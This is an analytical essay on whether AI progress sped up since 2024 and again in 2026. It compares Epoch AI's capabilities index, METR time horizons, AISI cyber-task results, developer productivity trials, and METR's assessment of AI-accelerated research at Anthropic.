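Nguyen and Fithian found something similar using METR's own data. They estimated an ability score for each of 26 models, allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve. After rescaling, the scores almost matched the logarithms of horizons calculated with METR's formula and a single slope for all models. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of general ability on METR's tasks. The match also makes it less likely that the bend in METR's line is explained by the tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which hardly differ in difficulty.

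### How a new axis makes or removes a bend

Suppose five models come out a year apart, and two scales agree up to a score of 110. Above 110, each point on scale A corresponds to half a point on scale B.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 100 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Scale B | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 |

The rate of progress doubles after year 3 on scale A but stays constant on scale B, so converting between the scales adds or removes the acceleration. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so the ranking cannot indicate which scale is right.

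Removing the bend from the real index would take a lot of rescaling. Epoch AI's joined lines rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, so each later point would have to count for about half as much as an earlier one. Equalizing the rates of progress before and after Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take even more rescaling. The frontier gained 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to that model, then 20 points in less than 14 months from there to GPT-5, so one point below 130 would have to be worth about six points above it. That ratio isn't very reliable, though, because GPT-4's score is uncertain.

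Some findings depend only on the order of the models' scores, not the size of the gaps between them. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. The reasoning model o1-mini outscored every non-reasoning model until GPT-4.5 came out five months later, and GPT-4.5 still scored below o1. Reasoning models therefore started with a lead over non-reasoning models. The claim that they then improved two or three times as fast is less certain, because it compares gains made at different points on the scale.

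### One distortion behind both bends

Lewis also suggests one way both measures could have wrongly shown acceleration. From 2024, researchers published many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, areas where reasoning models are strong. Suppose that models gain a steady 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight rises by 7 points a year. If new tests cut that weight to 30%, the index starts rising by 12 points a year, although neither ability is improving faster.

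As evidence, Lewis points to the slopes in Epoch AI's formula, which describe how sharply each benchmark separates models. On average, the slopes are about 1.5 times as steep for benchmarks from 2024 onwards as for earlier ones, or twice as steep without the penalty Epoch AI applies to extreme values. The formula allows for steeper slopes, so they do not inflate the index by themselves, but a clear trend in them suggests that the tests were changing along with the models.

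METR's tasks have a similar join between the single steps, which make up about a quarter of the total, and the longer tasks. Lewis found that models' overall success rate began rising faster at about the point where they ran out of single-step tasks. Longer tasks magnify small improvements, because many steps have to go right:

| Success on each step | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
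| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |

A gain of 7.5 percentage points on single steps becomes a gain of 48 points on the longer task. Steady progress in reliability could therefore look like acceleration once longer tasks determine the result. This would also explain why perfect scores on short tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon, since one curve has to fit both short and long tasks.

Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. The steeper slopes would look the same if the tests had changed and the index had correctly allowed for the change. They could also arise because most scores come from recent models, which score near the maximum on the old, easy benchmarks, and this makes those benchmarks' slopes hard to estimate. Lewis did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone, partly because the remaining data might be too sparse to show a real bend. For METR's series, a useful check would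 be whether the trend still bends in 2024 when fitted only to the longer tasks.

### Shared models and shared subjects

The two series also include many of the same models, and GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 help determine both trend lines. Comparing two measures requires common models, but it also means that accidents of timing affect both. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of the long-run trend, for example, both series exaggerate the later speed-up, and testing the same models a second time cannot correct for that.

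Both measures also lean towards programming and other work that computers can check. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, but part of that correlation is automatic because each benchmark is an input to the index. METR's horizons are now an input too, so part of their correlation with the index is also automatic.

Test designers also choose tasks with current models in mind, since a test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is will stay the same for new, longer tasks. Adding such tasks could bend METR's line in either direction even if models kept improving at the same rate.

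The best reply to these doubts comes from Epoch AI's forecasting tests of April 2026. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted held-back results best on three of four measures, which is good evidence that analysts had not just fitted a bend to noise. But the tests don't rule out Lewis's explanation. If new benchmarks stretched the scale from 2024 onwards, the held-back scores were on the stretched scale too, and a steeper line would predict them well. The exception, WeirdML V2, fits Lewis's account because it is a single benchmark, though it has little early data.

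### Time horizons for cyberattacks

Other groups have tested models on different tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, gives them cybersecurity tasks such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a web application. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task. The limit understates what the newest models can do but keeps the results comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

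In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not say whether this was a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

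AISI had also run short of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Two simulated attacks on company networks give evidence that does not depend on how long tasks take humans. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Earlier results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* show success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rising from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

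AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons since o1-preview, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months. This is good evidence of fast growth since late 2024, but weaker evidence that growth sped up in 2024, because the 8-month and 4.7-month figures are successive estimates rather than rates before and after a date.

A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, addresses more directly whether progress has sped up. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and found that these capabilities had a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. However, Lyptus used METR's method, so any distortion from measuring a task's difficulty by how long humans take could affect its results too.

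### Experienced developers at work

Lewis thinks economic results are the least bad measure of progress, because people care about them directly. They can also mislead forecasters. One reader of the essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it has, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

METR has studied one such result, the time programmers need to finish their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer than tasks without it, with an interval from 2% to 39%, using the AI tools of February to June 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that the developers believed AI had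 made them faster.

This was surprising because many of the tasks took about an hour, which was also about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tried to reconcile the two results by giving that model 18 tasks from two of the projects. Its code passed the original developers' automatic tests 38% of the time, roughly as expected from its horizon for tasks that averaged 1.3 hours. METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, and none was good enough for the project to accept. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. Even the attempts that passed the automatic tests would have needed about 26 minutes of further human work.

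The horizon was therefore a fair guide to whether the model could write working code, but not to whether a developer could use the code without repairs. The study was small, METR's staff judged the code themselves, and both projects had unusually strict standards.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It estimated a 4% reduction for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

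These estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made people less willing to accept the restriction. Many developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models materially speed up development. That is plausible, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect, so the conclusion rests partly on what developers told METR.

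Surveys give larger numbers. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. But in March 2025, AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. The survey and the trial covered different groups, and value is not the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to discount such answers. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group surveyed.

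The trial results and the time horizons at least moved in the same direction. METR's time horizon grew about fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Over the same period, AI went from slowing some developers down to probably saving them time, though they did not become five times as productive. METR ran no comparable trial before 2025, so the trials cannot show whether progress sped up in 2024.

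### How much the second measure adds

Agreement between the index and the horizons is most useful as evidence against errors that affect only one of them. A faulty mathematics question cannot lengthen a METR time horizon, and the original version of Epoch AI's index did not use METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. Unrelated mistakes of this kind are unlikely to have produced both bends.

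The benefit is smaller for errors due to chance. Ho and colleagues' method often raises false alarms, so one alarm should raise an analyst's confidence from 50% to only about 72%. If METR's series had the same false-alarm rate and its errors were independent, a second alarm would raise that to 87%. If the second alarm followed automatically from the first, confidence would stay at 72%. The two series share many models, so the right figure should be between 72% and 87%.

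Neither figure accounts for the possibility that a change in the tests distorted both series in the same way. Such a distortion could have produced the 2024 bend, and of these outside checks, only Lyptus's series compares growth since then with growth over a longer period. The evidence for rapid growth since late 2024 is stronger, because AISI found it with its own tasks and experts.

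## What caused the speed-up and whether a second one has begun

Analysts have proposed three main causes for the faster progress since 2024: reinforcement learning on tasks that computers can check, more computation spent on each answer, and larger investment. Each should affect the two measures differently. In 2026, the use of AI to do AI research became prominent as another possible cause. Most of the evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic.

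### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and money

If reinforcement learning drove the change, models should have jumped ahead when companies first used it on a large scale, then improved faster for as long as they kept expanding it. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits this pattern well. Reasoning models started almost 5 points above the older trend line and then gained 14 points a year, while other models gained 6. Separate lines for the two groups also gave the best forecasts in Epoch AI's comparison of curves. But that comparison only sorts models into two groups, so it can't show which feature of reasoning models produced the gain. Models without reasoning training also began improving faster in spring 2024. Early reinforcement learning on programming problems could explain this, but companies have published too little about their training to confirm it.

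The extra computation that reasoning models spend on each answer explains their initial jump in scores better than it explains the faster pace that followed. It should produce a single, immediate rise, and the pace would stay higher only if developers kept multiplying the computation. OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computation per answer than the ordinary versions, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In spring 2026 they scored 2 or 3 points higher on Epoch AI's index, which is about two months of progress on the recent trend. Reasoning models gain 8 points a year more than non-reasoning models did, so developers would need about three such increases every year to account for the difference.

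Rising investment should not change the pace of progress if budgets grow by the same factor every year. If models gain a fixed number of points whenever training computation quadruples, and it quadruples every year, the index rises in a straight line. The index would rise faster only if computation started growing faster, and it would keep accelerating only if computation's yearly growth factor kept rising. Globaia gives a single growth rate for frontier training computation, about fivefold a year since 2020, which would not produce a speed-up in 2024. The figure is imprecise, though, because Globaia also gives a doubling time of nine months, which equals only 2.5-fold growth a year.

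By Todd's count, the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Most of that growth came after the index began rising faster, so it looks more like a result of better models than the original cause of the speed-up. It may have helped pay for later progress.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Companies made these changes within months of one another. OpenAI's o1-preview combined large-scale reinforcement learning with long answers, so its scores can't be used to separate their effects. The causes also strengthen one another, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long answer, and both cost money. Epoch AI's first test could only narrow the break in its index to a 17-month window, which is too wide to match the break to any one change.

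AI companies sped up at different times. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist split the Epoch Capabilities Index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled.

The published scores broadly agree. OpenAI's best score rose only 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then almost 14 in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1. Anthropic was already gaining about 12 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before it released a reasoning model. Over the next 19 months it averaged about 15 points a year.

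nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later break was the same speed-up from reinforcement learning, arriving about a year after OpenAI's. If so, each company sped up once, and the industry's frontier did not speed up twice. This is a serious alternative to the idea that AI research assistants caused Anthropic's break. Its weak point is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than six months before its own trend turned. The explanation works only if Anthropic kept this kind of training fairly small until late 2025, which outsiders cannot check.

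### Whether reinforcement learning can keep growing

If reinforcement learning explains the faster pace, it may not last. This training began as a tiny share of the total cost, so companies could multiply it many times without spending much more. Once it takes up half the budget, its share can double only once more. The invented figures below show what happens if total training computation quadruples every year.

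| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training computation | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| Share for reinforcement learning | 1% | 10% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning computation | 1 | 40 | 800 | 3,840 | 15,360 |
| Growth over the year before | | 40-fold | 20-fold | 4.8-fold | 4-fold |

Reinforcement learning grows 40-fold and then 20-fold while its share of the budget is rising. Once that share stops rising, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Frontier progress would speed up for two or three years, then return to roughly its old rate. Until it slowed, an analyst could not tell this temporary speed-up from a permanent one.

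By late 2026 that limit may have been close. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning's share of training computation was already very high and might be impossible to double again. Companies do not publish the figure, so this is a guess.

One reply is that the limit applies to computation, but better training tasks and methods can produce more progress from the same amount of it. METR, which saw some of Anthropic's internal figures on this, found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

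Another reply is that the slowdown has not arrived. Epoch AI's reasoning line stayed straight from September 2024 to June 2026, and the record models of autumn 2026 were on or above it. This is evidence against predictions that the pace would fall by then, but only weak evidence against the argument itself. Companies decide how to train a model months before they release it, so a limit they reached in mid-2026 might not appear in public scores until 2027.

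### Todd's review of early 2026

In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd asked whether a second acceleration had begun. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and had announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after that. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the existing trend.

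Todd thought these results came from two different indices that disagreed, and guessed that Anthropic's contained more programming and agent tasks. A commenter pointed out that both results used the same Anthropic data, which Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale to plot Mythos beside OpenAI's and Google's models. Mythos was therefore far ahead of Anthropic's own trend but roughly on the industry's, as we would expect if Anthropic was catching up.

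Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it may have been about five times larger.
- Models were learning general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that carry over to much longer tasks.
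- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could make progress three times as fast.

He found the first two most plausible. A larger model brings gains forward, so it produces a one-time jump in capabilities unless the company can keep increasing model size at the same rate. The other two would produce a continuing acceleration.

Todd also named a test, METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos. He expected it to be around 6 hours if Anthropic's index was right. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, another analysis of Mythos, used the jump in the index to predict a 50% horizon of 87 hours. METR's estimates were much lower:

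| | Predicted from Anthropic's index | METR's estimate | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 40 hours (Todd), 87 hours (*Over Eight Months*) | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| 80% horizon | 6 hours (Todd) | 3.1 hours | 1.6 to 6.7 hours |

The 80% horizon was still high, doubling about every 70 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos, much faster than METR's usual trend of 129 days. If the horizon were at the low end of its interval, the doubling time would be 138 days, so the result fits either an acceleration or the existing trend.

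Todd found a similar puzzle in revenue. Anthropic's had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, and it would have done so even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same. The industry's frontier can accelerate in the same way when a company that is improving faster takes the lead.

### From faster engineers to faster progress

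Todd doubted that AI research assistants could explain Mythos, because a large gain in individual productivity produces a much smaller gain in progress. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff said on average that Mythos made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the real figure was about 1.6. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

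A rough calculation with invented shares shows why. Suppose engineering takes up 70% of researchers' time. Doing it 1.6 times as fast cuts their total time from 100 hours to 30 + 70/1.6, or about 74 hours, so they work 1.36 times as fast. But research also needs computation for experiments, so algorithmic progress speeds up by less. If a 1% increase in work raises its pace by 0.7%, that pace rises by a factor of 1.36^0.7, or about 1.24. If better algorithms account for 70% of overall progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs and more data at an unchanged pace, overall progress becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.24, or about 1.17 times as fast.

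Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress. It also said, as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that the advances behind Mythos Preview came without significant help from AI. If that is right, Mythos may be evidence that progress got faster, but not that AI caused the speed-up.

The survey was weak evidence in any case. It was informal and leaned towards the staff who used AI most, as Todd noted, and METR's trial of early 2025 had already shown that developers can overestimate such gains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Redwood Research argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that more careful interviews with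 staff could settle much of the disagreement.

### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic reported a larger effect in its August 2026 risk report, which covered events up to 15 July. The company wrote that AI had clearly sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

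The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research work Claude does. It divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from a general request, with a person approving the result. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, Globaia reports, but no task was fully automated.

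Anthropic used Claude to make these ratings and checked them against staff ratings. Claude and a staff member gave the same rating 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members gave the same rating only 35% of the time, so the boundary between levels is unclear. The ratings measure how much work Claude does, not how much that speeds up research. Even if Claude took over many routine tasks, the pace could still be limited by people choosing which experiments to run. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

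### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined training computation, hiring, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and records of how Anthropic staff used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

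METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. The METR staff who worked on the project disagreed among themselves, but most held this view.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the index, known as AECI. Scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. Todd had heard that Anthropic had set its scale incorrectly, by giving 130 to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. That would not affect the ratio between the two rates. The choice of models matters more:

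| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR's figure is higher than the one in the system card mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. If the older models are dated by release and the newest by the end of training, the recent line is too steep. Moving the last point two months later would spread the 29-point gain over 14 months instead of 12, which is about 25 points a year,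 and the ratio would be about 1.7.

The drop to 1.4 when all developers' models are included has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have lagged behind the frontier in 2025, in which case part of its recent gain is catching up and 1.4 is the more accurate figure. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make past progress look too fast and 1.4 too low. METR did not choose between the two explanations.

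The mix of tests could also favour Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models score higher on software than their overall index value would predict. This has been true of most Claude generations, though, and an advantage that raises every Claude score by a similar amount doesn't make the trend line steeper. The tests would create a false acceleration only if they favoured the newest Claude models more than the older ones.

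### A jump at Mythos or a steeper line

METR's two straight lines do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways, and a version with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the scores well. In another version, the steeper slope began ten weeks after Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, and was 1.69 times the earlier one.

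dprkay also found that Opus models alone had recently gained almost 35 points a year. The larger Mythos models were gaining more slowly, so the Opus models would soon overtake them if this continued. Anthropic may have been using Mythos to help train the Opus models, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. dprkay warned that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

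METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This seems to count against Todd's suggestion of one unusually large training run, but both could be true, because a single large run could raise Mythos above the line even if computation grew no faster on average over the year. The figures that would show whether this happened are not public.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

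METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, took this to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. One way to reach that figure is to split the twofold speed-up into a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, for AI and a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for everything else.

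This helps to reconcile METR with Anthropic. The August report's claim was about the speed-up caused by AI, while METR's headline figure covers faster progress from any cause. METR's central estimates were that the pace of progress had doubled by October, but that AI's contribution was still less than a twofold speed-up. Even so, METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

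The timing is evidence against AI as the original cause. The faster pace began around October 2025, when Claude was mostly assisting with research, and five months later Claude led only 1% of the work. METR agreed that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted, one called hiring the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. A third favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

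The evidence for AI's influence in late 2026 comes largely from staff estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the strongest internal model made them 12 times as productive, about double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast.

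The AECI scores are another reason for doubt. Staff estimates rose from about 2 in February to 12 in October. If those gains had translated fully into faster progress, the trend in AECI scores should have become several times steeper during 2026, but a single straight line fits the year reasonably well. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, so it may have underestimated the latest pace. It also listed reasons it might have overestimated the pace: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR allowed, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

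Readers can't weigh most of this evidence for themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies speed up. In the statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

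Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated the acceleration to attract investors, though it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Its public report had given a lower estimate than METR's.

### Whether progress now feeds on itself

In a feedback loop, better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. The loop keeps accelerating progress only if each gain in AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement slows it down. Otherwise, AI assistance could raise the pace of progress once without raising it further.

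If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old one, 2027 will bring two years of progress at the earlier rate. With a feedback loop, in which gains in AI speed up later research, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years. Three months before METR's report, even the project's most bullish forecaster gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. The team has since revised its forecasts sharply, but it calls the new analysis highly preliminary, and much of the result comes from the model's assumption that this loop exists.

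Writers at the newsletter Scheme replied that a one-time jump fits METR's data equally well, Globaia reports. They suggested that a single larger training run might explain much of the gain and that the lasting speed-up could be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. Cost may also limit AI assistance. dprkay calculated from OpenAI's figures that the heaviest users among its researchers were spending about $7,500 a day on AI at list prices, double what they spent five weeks earlier. Spending can't keep doubling at that pace for long, though cheaper models could postpone the limit.

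The first public check came four days after METR's report, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI scored it at 174, compared with 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June. That is a gain of about 27 points a year, or about 20 after a rough allowance for the change in Epoch AI's method. Both rates are well above the industry trend of 14, and the higher one is close to the pace METR found inside Anthropic. But the calculation uses only two models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released between them, scored close to the old trend. The public scores are therefore better evidence of a recent acceleration at Anthropic than of one across the industry, and they do not measure how much of it AI caused.
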